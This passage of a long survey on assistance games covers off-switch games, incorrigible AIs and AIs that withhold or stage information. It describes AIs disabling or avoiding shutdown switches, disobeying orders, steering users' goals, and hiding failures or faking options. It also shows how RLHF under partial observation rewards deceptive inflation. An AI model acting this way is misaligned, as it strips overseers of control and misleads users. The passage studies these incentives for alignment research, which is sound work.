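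The robot that planned with the learning model pushed hard at first. The simulated users adopted its goal or its way of moving, so it could then help less, and the total penalty for the task was lower. A second robot had the same reward but assumed that users never learn. It didn't push hard enough to change them, and after a period of disagreement that added to its penalty, it carried out their commands. This comparison isolates the effect of the human model better than the bottle experiment does, since nothing else differed between the two robots. But the simulated users learned by rules that the researchers had written.

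The study with real people tested something less contentious, whether the robot could teach users how the arm behaved. Participants used finger gestures in front of a webcam to guide the arm around four targets, and the researchers made the arm drift to one side. This time the reward included a term for the user's understanding of the arm. The robot taught people about the drift by exaggerating it early on. The researchers trained the learning model on recordings of 12 people and tested the robot on 10 others. Those 10 gave commands significantly closer to optimal with the teaching robot than when they learned on their own (p = 0.001).

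Participants' ratings of how well they performed and how well they understood the arm did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a benefit. They also warn that if users have a systematic bias, such as thinking only a step ahead, the network will compensate by learning the wrong values for θ, and the robot could influence people in unintended ways.

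### Who decides which goal is better

The case for guidance is that users don't always know the better route. The robot's sensors may detect that a tray is full when the user hasn't looked, and a robot that only follows commands will help the user make the mistake. If the robot is wrong, guidance that stops when the user resists does little harm.

The objection is that the designer has already decided which route is better by setting the reward. In the invented example, raising the value of the efficient goal from 10 to 12 lowers the threshold for insisting from one half to one third. Keeping that value at 10 but cutting the penalty for insisting from 2 to 1 lowers the threshold to one quarter. Neither change has anything to do with the user. Tian and colleagues state that their simulated robot "knows best", and they measure the distance between the user's preferences and the robot's as an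 error in the user's internal model. That makes sense for a drifting arm or a full tray, but someone who likes to reach straight for the cup may accept a higher risk of fumbling it.

Adaptability is also a poor guide to who needs correcting, because it measures how readily people yield, not whether they are mistaken. The robot will push a user who tends to defer to machines, even if they have a good reason for choosing the left-hand bottle, and will give way to a stubborn user who is wrong. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the ethics of social robots, warns that people may hand decisions to a robot out of trust and convenience.

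In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings, even unintentionally, to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designer rather than the interests people would endorse on reflection. They think influence can be acceptable if it openly helps people pursue their own goals, and people understand it well enough to refuse and are free to do so.

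The bottle robot does well on refusal by these standards because it usually gives way. Whether it serves the user depends entirely on how the designer chose the values 11 and 10. The simulated learners do worse on transparency because their model of the task leaves out the robot's contribution. Andriella and colleagues add that measuring influence isn't enough, since an evaluation has to compare that influence with the user's own goals. They also describe a slower harm, in which a robot repeatedly guides people toward what it has inferred they need and they come to expect it to decide. Standard measures of efficiency would count this as success because users would put in less effort.

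In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), participants could change the robot's share of control at any point during a grasping task. This lets people limit how strongly a robot guides them, but not choose which goal it favors.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes making the arm move in ways that clearly show which goal the robot has inferred, so that the user can correct it. If the robot were pushing a goal of its own, the same clarity would help the user make an informed refusal, but in the bounded-memory model it would also make the push more effective. In the invented example, a user with an adaptability of 0.75 who can't tell which bottle the arm is heading for switches with probability 0.375, which is too low for insisting to be worthwhile. If the movement is unmistakable, the probability rises to 0.75, which is high enough.

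## Assistance games in which the person's goal is fixed

The bottle robot had an incentive to change people's goals because its designers had ranked the bottles for it. An assistance game has no such ranking. Instead, the AI and the person share the person's reward function, which only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed these games as a formal definition of the alignment problem, and its title is still used as another name for them.

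### One reward function that only the person knows

Before play begins, chance picks a value θ that describes what the person wants. The person sees θ. The AI doesn't, though it knows how likely each value was. At each step both players see the situation s, the person takes an action a_H and the AI takes an action a_R. Both then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

and s, a_H and a_R together determine how likely each next situation is. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The AI's policy needs only the current situation and the AI's probabilities for θ.

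Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Here θ is a number between 0 and 1, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The person makes two items while the AI watches, and then the AI makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the AI starts out treating all values as equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the person does this, an AI that expects people to act as if they were alone will conclude that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each, the AI will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the AI's, so they do better by choosing items that teach the AI what to make.

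In these games, the person has one unchanging reward function and knows what it is, and their actions are evidence about it. The model doesn't specify how reliably the person acts. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve the games that also doesn't require the person to be rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an AI that helps a simulated player build structures in the video game Minecraft. There are about 10^400 possible goals, but the player's goal stays the same throughout.

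### Changing what people do without changing what they want

As in hindsight optimization, the AI's actions can change the situation but not the person's goal, θ, so by the path test the AI has no incentive to change θ.

Persuading the person to request something easier doesn't help the AI either. If it talks someone who prefers staples into requesting paperclips, the reward still depends on the person's fixed goal, θ, so the paperclips are worth as little as before. An AI that plans correctly also accounts for its own influence on the request. If it could have talked anyone into asking for paperclips, the request is no evidence about θ. Some other learning methods lack this safeguard, so an agent using them can rig what it learns.

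The AI can still gain by changing what the person does, like the robot that steered people toward critical decision points to learn their goals. Suppose the person wants either only paperclips or only staples, with equal probability, and is busy with something else. Without more information, the AI does best by making 50 of each, for 50 points. If it interrupts and holds up one of each, it loses 1 point, but the person points to the one they want and the AI makes 90 of those, for 89 points in total. Every optimal policy interrupts, so the AI has an influence incentive, although it concerns only the person's behavior.

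An AI may also raise the reward by changing what the person believes, for example by telling them that the staples have run out. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) also keeps θ fixed, but proves that an AI can sometimes gain by withholding information when people see only part of the situation.

Other people have less protection, because the AI doesn't share their reward. Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, imagines two people who want different mixes of two vaccines, each with an AI assistant. Both people's goals are fixed. One assistant can poison the other person to stop them giving feedback, which changes what the other person's assistant learns and therefore which vaccines it makes. Ward argues more generally that an AI will interfere with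 someone's choice when interfering is worth more to it than seeing what they would have chosen. Ward suggests having assistants assume that people's values are similar, so that the other person's choices are informative and worth preserving. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that this could only work for a while, since the choices lose their value once the assistant has learned what it can from them.

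### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether an AI would let people turn it off. The AI is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person. It can act immediately without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the AI off.

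Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, and the person can tell which. The AI's options are worth

act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

defer to a flawless person: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

defer to a person who errs 30% of the time: 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.3 × (−10) = 5

The AI leaves the decision to the flawless person but not to the one who errs. Deferring to a person with error rate e is worth 8 − 10e. This is more than 6, the value of acting at once, only if e is below 0.2, which is also the probability that the AI's own action would be wrong. When the stakes are the same in both directions, the AI defers only if it assumes the person makes fewer mistakes than it would.

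Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a flawless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad, because the AI can learn from the person's decision which it is. A flawless person would press the off switch only when the action is bad. If the AI instead assumed that the switch was pressed just as often, 20 percent of the time, but at random, waiting would be worth only 0.8 times the action's expected value of 6, or 4.8.

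They also work out the case in which the AI's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

where P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess, and E[π′] measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value. Deference needs both an uncertain AI and a person whose choices track what is good for them. The paper's example of the opposite case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any kind of uncertainty and any pattern of human error.

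An AI that learns will defer less. If the person errs 10 percent of the time, deferring is worth 7 in the example, and the AI waits. If the AI then gathers evidence that raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.8 to 0.95, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring only 8.5, so the AI bypasses the person even though they are as reliable as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI with another source of information might disable the switch first, then learn what it needs and decide alone. Designers can't prevent this simply by keeping the AI very uncertain, because it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose.

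According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), when the person and the AI each have private information, giving either of them more can make the AI defer more or less. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirm that when the person has limited rationality, the AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

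### When the AI has the wrong list of possible goals

The case for deference assumes that the AI considers the action's true value possible. Suppose a programming error makes the AI read the −10 in the example as +10. The action then seems to be worth 10 whatever the person wants, while deferring to someone who errs 1 percent of the time seems to be worth only 9.9. The AI therefore acts at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.

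Carey (2017) built a series of games around this problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In the first, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error makes the AI's reward function for the risky action 2 + 52θ. The risky action then seems to be worth 2 or 54, so the AI takes it whatever the person orders. In half of those cases, 5 percent overall, the real result is −50. This lowers the expected reward by 2.5, and the person can never gain more than 2, so the expected reward is negative however they play.

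A shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers hard-wire the AI to obey, the person can order the safe action and press the button when the AI does something else, which gives an expected reward of 0.9. But a faulty AI that can avoid situations where the button works will do so. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what the AI would have earned by continuing, any small benefit from avoiding the button makes avoiding it worthwhile. Carey concludes that an AI needs a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong, and gives the AI no incentive to remove it.

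One reply is that a robot can serve a person better by sometimes disobeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that decides whether to follow a person's orders. A robot that follows every order can't do better than the person's own judgement. A robot with a correct model that uses the orders to infer what the person wants does at least as well on average, and better if the person ever makes mistakes. As it learns what the person wants, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are right.

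Milli and colleagues also examined what happens when the robot's model of what the person wants is wrong. For example, a robot with three speeds might have a reward function that includes speed but not noise. Under its model, the best speed is always either fast or slow. If someone orders medium speed as a compromise between getting the job done and keeping the house quiet, the robot treats the order as a mistake. In simulations, robots that were missing relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore err on the side of including more.

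The method of inference also matters. A robot can choose the θ that makes the person's orders most likely, ignoring how plausible that θ was beforehand. Such a robot will follow a first order if any possible θ would justify it. Its actions also don't depend on how error-prone it assumes the person to be, which avoids one of the off-switch game's main weaknesses. Milli and colleagues used this method to build a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, the robot stays obedient. In simulations, the test improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

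Carey objects that the test relies on the robot correctly identifying what the person ordered. Suppose a bug makes the robot record two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It will predict every order perfectly, pass the test and then repeatedly perform the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down. The test can find gaps in a robot's model of what people want, but not this kind of error.

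In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI has an incentive to allow oversight because of the rewards it has learned, rather than because it is uncertain about the person's goal. Uncertainty therefore matters less, but the rewards still have to be right.

A robot with a correct list of goals can still be impossible to correct if it misreads what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who each have one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot thinks A has only a 20 percent chance of being the goal. If the robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, seeing the person place a block at the side doubles the odds of A from 1:4 to 1:2, because someone who wanted B would be equally likely to start on top.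 The robot still builds B. A block on top would make it certain of B. The person therefore can't get shape A whatever they do, and the same is true whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B.

If the robot instead expects people to send signals, it assumes that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make that clear. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, whatever it thought before. But someone who wanted B and put a block at the side without thinking will get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that people may not signal this way, but argue that a robot that responds more strongly to their actions still gives them more control.

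### A person who is still finding out

People often don't know what they want until they have tried it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the value of each option is fixed, but the person has to learn it from experience. The main experiments have 50 rounds and four options, each of which gives 1 point with some unknown probability. In each round, the person suggests an option and the robot decides which one to use. The person then sees whether that option gave a point, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

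A robot that assumes the person already knows their preferences can do well by choosing whatever they suggest most often. But imagine someone whose first meal at an excellent new café happens to be bad. They go back to their usual café and keep suggesting it, and the robot takes this as evidence that they prefer it. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can stay stuck with the worse option forever. They also simulated people with different ways of learning and compared the total reward with what the same people earned without help:

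| How the simulated person chooses | Robot with the correct learning model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that could still prove good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
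| Uses a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot treated the person's learning as noise, its help was worse than no help in four of the five cases. The person who switched options after every failure did poorly alone but gained the most from a robot with the correct model, because each suggestion showed the robot whether the previous option had produced a reward.

In another version, the robot could either choose an option itself or let the person choose. When it modeled the person as still learning what they liked, it first tried different options to help them find out. Then it watched what they chose, and finally used the option that seemed best. When it assumed that the person already knew what they liked, it skipped the first stage. The robot's objective was the same in both cases, so its incentive to influence what people learn about their own tastes came from how it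 modeled them.

These people were all simulated, and each option had a fixed value for them to discover. If real people come to like whatever they get used to, the same exploration could create a taste instead of revealing one, and the robot might not be able to tell the difference from their later choices.

### When the goal does change

Suppose a robot assumes that people choose what they prefer 80 percent of the time, and it has seen someone choose paperclips over staples ten times. The person then comes to prefer staples. At first the robot treats each choice of staples as a mistake. Each choice of paperclips quadrupled the odds that the person prefers paperclips, and each choice of staples now divides those odds by four. If the robot started with even odds, it needs eleven choices of staples to conclude that the person preferred staples all along and that the first ten choices were mistakes.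 After a hundred choices of paperclips, it would need 101 choices of staples.

The robot may have caused the change itself, perhaps by producing so many paperclips that the person got sick of them. Its model gives it no incentive to change the person's goal, but also no way to notice that it has done so. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how far a system shifts someone's preferences and limiting both the total shift and its speed. A model with a single fixed θ can't be used to measure this, because the shift it calculates is always zero. The measurement also needs a baseline, which would vary with the setting and might be minimal intervention for a recommender system or the effect of a human tutor for an AI tutor.

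Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, let θ differ from one round to the next. The person and the assistant learn separately, and over many rounds their average reward approaches at least 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The assistant can therefore cope with changing preferences, but the guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can alter it. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant were influencing the person.

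In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design an AI that maximizes people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. They avoid estimating people's current goals, partly because those goals change. In the simplest case, someone who can be sure of reaching any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. The score doesn't depend on which of the four they actually want, so the AI gains nothing by changing their mind. It does gain by increasing what they can do, including by helping them reason and coordinate better. It could also shift their preferences as a side effect, without affecting its score.

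## An assistant that withholds information to help

In most of the assistance games so far, the person sees the whole situation, but real users often don't. For example, an assistant that searches the web and returns a summary has read pages that its user never will. Emmons and colleagues therefore study partially observable assistance games, in which the person and the AI get separate observations of the situation and each can affect what the other observes. Even an AI that shares the person's goals exactly can have reasons to hide things in these games, and those reasons depend on the human model.

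### What counts as interference

A first observation is less informative than a second if someone could produce the first from the second alone. A blurred photograph is less informative than the sharp original because anyone with the original can blur it. An AI's action interferes with a person's observations if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative observation. An AI that closes a shutter during rain is not interfering, even though it blocks the view, because leaving the shutter open would have let the rain in.

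The main example concerns CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. A person asks their computer which of ten versions are available and then installs one. They earn 1 point if that version is available and works with their other software, and 0 otherwise. The AI knows which versions are compatible, but it can only remove versions from the list before the person sees it.

Suppose there are three versions instead of ten. Versions 1 and 2 are available, and versions 2 and 3 are compatible. If the AI gives the person the full list of available versions, they have to guess between 1 and 2 and earn 0.5 on average. If the AI removes the incompatible versions, only 2 is left and the person earns 1.

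Removing version 1 is interference at the level of actions, since the shorter list shows less about what is available. Emmons and colleagues also define interference at the level of policies, which takes into account what the person can infer from knowing the AI's policy. Someone who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the shorter list that version 2 is both available and compatible, which they could not have learned from the full list. However, they can no longer tell whether version 1 is available. Since neither list can be produced from the other, filtering is not less informative than showing everything, so it does not interfere at the policy level.

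Both definitions cover some odd cases. Hiding a fact the person already knows can count as interference. So can doing nothing, for example if the AI knows a door is locked and could have shown the person by trying the handle.

### A person who plays optimally

In every optimal pair of policies for the CUDA example, the AI removes versions from the list. The person only needs to pick a version they can see. The AI therefore has an influence incentive even though the person makes no mistakes and their goal never changes.

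This incentive comes from the AI's private knowledge. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person observes everything the AI observes, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even at the level of actions. In one example, the AI installs CUDA on a remote machine with logging off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the AI turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The AI therefore turns logging on and reveals its failures, whereas RLHF can reward hiding them.

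At the policy level, Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference, whatever the AI knows privately. The proof relies on a person always being able to discard information. If an optimal AI policy interferes, the proof replaces it with the more informative policy and has the person blur each observation before acting on it. The person then acts as before, so the reward is the same. Since the new policy might also be open to improvement, the proof picks the optimal policy that leaves the person least uncertain about the situation.

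A classic theorem shows that more information never makes a single rational decision-maker worse off. The result is a version of that theorem for two players who share a goal. It requires the person to know the AI's policy and respond to it optimally.

### A person who just picks what they like

People rarely use their choices as coded messages. Emmons and colleagues say a person acts naively if, whenever a choice doesn't change the situation, they pick the option with the highest immediate reward, even if another would give the AI useful information.

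In their example, someone picks one of two computers on a shared cluster to run a job. Each computer is either a GPU machine, built around graphics chips, or a CPU machine, built around ordinary processors from Intel or AMD. The right pick is worth 1. Later the AI must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the person, and the right choice is worth 10. In this case the person's two options are both CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD, so their pick would reveal only which brand they like. But the AI can alter the display so that one of them looks like a GPU machine.

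If the person is equally likely to prefer either type, and either brand, the expected totals are

show the true choice: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

show a false choice: 0.5 + 10 = 10.5

The person loses half a point from the false choice because they can now pick their favorite brand only by luck, but the AI learns which type they prefer. The best response to a naive person therefore interferes at both levels, even though the AI has no private knowledge to convey.

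A person who was not naive could make the withholding unnecessary. They might choose the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", ignoring the brands. That also earns 10.5, but the person and the AI would have to agree on the code beforehand. Letting only the AI send messages doesn't help, because the person has the missing information. If both can send messages, the person can pick their favorite brand and separately state which type they prefer, which earns 11. Emmons and colleagues prove that with free two-way communication there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the person acts naively and takes observations at face value, and the AI does not interfere at either level.

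They also point out that the AI could just ask if it had only one decision to make, but an assistant that makes many decisions would soon become a nuisance if it asked about each one.

### A person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake

The third reason to interfere applies even when neither side has anything private to communicate. Suppose a person has to run a command with one of two options, or flags. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show the person the full manual, which gives the value of each flag, or a short summary, which shows only which flag is better. To a person who has seen only the summary, the better flag is worth 4 on average.

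Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational with b = 1. After reading the manual, they choose correctly 99.9 percent of the time when the better flag is worth 7, but only 73.1 percent of the time when it is worth 1. With the summary, they always see a choice between 4 and 0, and choose correctly 98.2 percent of the time. The expected rewards are

full manual: 0.5 × 0.999 × 7 + 0.5 × 0.731 × 1 ≈ 3.86

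summary: 0.982 × 4 ≈ 3.93

The AI therefore gives the summary, which is interference at the policy level too. The proof for an optimal person no longer applies, because once a Boltzmann-rational person has read that the stakes are low, they can't choose as if they hadn't read it.

For every value of b, Emmons and colleagues prove, some game has this property. Only the product of b and the rewards affects the person's choices, so a less reliable person needs the same game with larger rewards. In the original game, the best choice depends on b:

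| b | Expected reward with full manual | Expected reward with summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

Oddly, the least reliable people get the longest document. For someone who chooses almost at random, the gain over a coin flip is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in value between the options. The manual gives differences of 7 and 1, whose squares average 25, while the summary gives a difference of 4, whose square is 16. More reliable people rarely choose wrongly when the difference is 4 or 7, so the better document for them depends mainly on how often the manual shows a difference of 1.

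The formula contains nothing about the manual's length or difficulty, although Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. The manual does harm only by revealing that the choice sometimes matters little. Under the formula, a person who learns this picks the wrong flag 27 percent of the time, despite having just read which one is right. That might describe someone who barely pays attention to minor choices. If real users follow the manual, the summary gains them nothing, and an AI that relies on this choice model will withhold information for no reason.

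In *Attention Management* (2020), the economists Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei model a well-meaning sender and a reader who decides how much information is worth the effort of reading. They prove that full disclosure is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, leaving some information out can get the reader to focus on what matters more. Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), considers a teacher preparing a student for an exam on which each answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". If concentrating takes the student relatively little effort, the teacher may do best by presenting some true or false answers as uncertain. If it takes more, the teacher may do best by making uncertain answers look more one-sided than they are.

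This version of the argument is hard to apply to assistance games because it depends on the teacher and student having different objectives. The teacher cares about the exam score but not the student's effort. A student who cares about both can't be better off with less material, because they could have skipped the same parts themselves. An AI that fully shared the student's objective, including the dislike of effort, would not have this reason to withhold material.

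### Hiding products from a shopper

Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing one of five products to see how these incentives trade off. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees the first attribute of every product, and the AI sees the second attribute of some of them. The AI hides a fixed number of products, from none to four, and the person makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among the rest, based only on the first attribute. The AI does best by hiding the products with the lowest second attribute, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

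The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. They first let the AI see two of the second attributes and varied b from 0.01 to 100. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for the person, even though the AI knew two attributes and the person knew five. As the person became more reliable, hiding products did more harm because it removed options that the person had good reason to like.

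They then varied how many second attributes the AI could see. When it saw none, every hidden product lowered the reward. The more it saw, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. The averages can be worked out exactly for a person who chooses completely at random and for one who always picks the product with the highest visible attribute:

| Products hidden | Random person, AI sees 2 | Reliable person, AI sees 0 | Reliable person, AI sees 2 | Reliable person, AI sees 5 |
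|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Hiding too much can cancel the benefit. When the AI knows all five second attributes and hides four products, a reliable person does no better than if it had hidden none. People also do worse when the AI gets b wrong. An AI that sees two attributes and mistakes a reliable person for a random one will hide four products, and the person will average 1.21 instead of a possible 1.35.

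No real people took part in that work, but there is evidence that narrowing people's options can help them. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a forest fire by putting out one burning square at a time. An AI scored the squares and let players choose only among those that scored close to the best one. With the best cutoff, players did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and about 2 percent better than the AI alone. Most of the improvement probably came from the AI, which was much better than unaided players, but people still added something it lacked.

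The game faded the squares that players weren't allowed to choose but left them visible. The experiment therefore supports restricting choices, not concealing them. It also suggests that an AI can get much of the benefit of narrowing choices without hiding any.

### What free communication leaves out

In the CUDA example, the AI could write "versions 2 and 3 are compatible". Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI can send unlimited free messages to a person who acts optimally, it never has to interfere through its actions. They don't think this settles the matter, because messages take time and effort to read, and people and AIs may misunderstand each other. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models such burdens explicitly, with separate penalties for asking the person and for the person's oversight.

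In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the AI and the person can each send one message before the AI decides whether to act or wait for approval. If the AI has enough possible messages to report everything it has seen, it can always wait without losing any reward. If it has fewer, adding one more possible message never lowers the best achievable reward, but in some games it makes an AI that always waited almost never wait.

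The same work also considers a person who ignores what they could learn from the AI's decision to wait. In some games, this person does worse with better information, so an AI that could choose how much to show them would have a reason to show less.

The theorems for an optimal person assume that the person and the assistant have already found an optimal pair of policies, which is extremely hard to compute in general. In the learning method that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose, the person rarely changes policy and the assistant does most of the adapting. This is more realistic than expecting the two to agree on an elaborate code in advance.

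An AI that can't speak privately may also have a reason to withhold information, even from a perfectly rational person, because someone else may hear it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe two rivals looking for a treasure that is in one of two places. If both look in the right place, they split it. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If an AI tells only one of them where it is, that person's average rises to three quarters, but if both hear the advice, each is back to half. Mattsson and colleagues also show that, in another game, an AI whose advice is public can help one side by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing everything.

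### Editing or manipulation

Emmons and colleagues call this behavior interference instead of deception because a person who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate beliefs. That person will be less certain than they could have been, but not systematically wrong. The same is true of someone who only has an accurate sense of which policies the AI might be using.

Most users don't know that the AI filters the CUDA list, so they will conclude that the missing versions are unavailable. They still install the right version, and the example ends there, so the false belief doesn't affect the reward in the game. But it could cause problems later if they need one of the missing versions for another computer.

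Whether hiding things is good editing therefore depends largely on whether the user is told. A list headed "compatible versions only", with a button to show the rest, would help the user just as much without misleading them. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems tell users when they interfere and let users override the interference. The faded squares in the wildfire game show users that the AI is interfering but don't let them override it.

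The false choice between computers is harder to defend. Disclosing it each time would defeat its purpose, since a person who knew that both machines had CPUs would go back to choosing by brand. A general warning that some choices are staged might keep the person's beliefs accurate on average, and the AI does use the answer to serve them better. But it gets that answer by showing them an option that doesn't exist, when it could have asked them directly and let them have the machine they preferred.

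All these results assume that the AI's goals match the person's exactly, which a user can't verify from a filtered list. An AI that removes versions because they are incompatible and one that removes them to promote a particular product may produce the same list. A user who can see what was removed has some chance of telling the two AIs apart.

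## Feedback from people who see only part of what the AI did

An assistant that fully shared its user's goals would turn logging on and let its failures show, because the user could then choose better. RLHF, however, rewards an assistant according to an evaluator's judgement. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything the AI did, but a person rating a chatbot may see only its reply and never see the failure. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training rewards when evaluators see only part of what the AI did.

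### What the reward model learns

Let s stand for the full sequence of events, G(s) for its total value to the evaluator, and O(s) for the part the evaluator sees, such as a log file. After seeing a log o, the evaluator gives each possible sequence a probability B(s | o). These probabilities form a belief matrix B, with one row for each log and one column for each sequence. The evaluator's estimate of the value behind a log is the average

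(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all sequences s

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational about these estimates, so the chance of preferring log o to log o′ depends on the difference (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′). The learning algorithm takes this to be the difference in real value between the two sequences. When it works backwards from the evaluator's choices, it therefore recovers

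G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

plus a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Two sequences that leave the same log get the same score, whatever happened in them. With unlimited comparisons, the best policy under RLHF is the one whose work looks best on average. This derivation requires that a given sequence always produces the same log. The problem also affects direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

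### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Write J(π) for the average real value of a policy π and J_obs(π) for its average apparent value. The overestimation error E⁺(π) is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the policy's work, counting zero for any sequence they don't overrate. The underestimation error E⁻(π) does the same for underrating. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects, π, with a policy π* that is really optimal:

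- π shows deceptive inflation if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). It looks better than the optimal policy, and the evaluator overrates it more.
- π shows overjustification if E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). The evaluator underrates it less, but the work itself is worse.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture. The paper's example is a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would inform the advisor better but leave no time for planning.

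The main theorem states that if π is optimal under RLHF but not in reality, and π* is optimal in reality but not under RLHF, then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any sequence, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals the apparent value minus the real value. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The policy π looks better than π* but is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for π. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both. The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are, and they may be trivial in a given case.

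### When hiding an error pays

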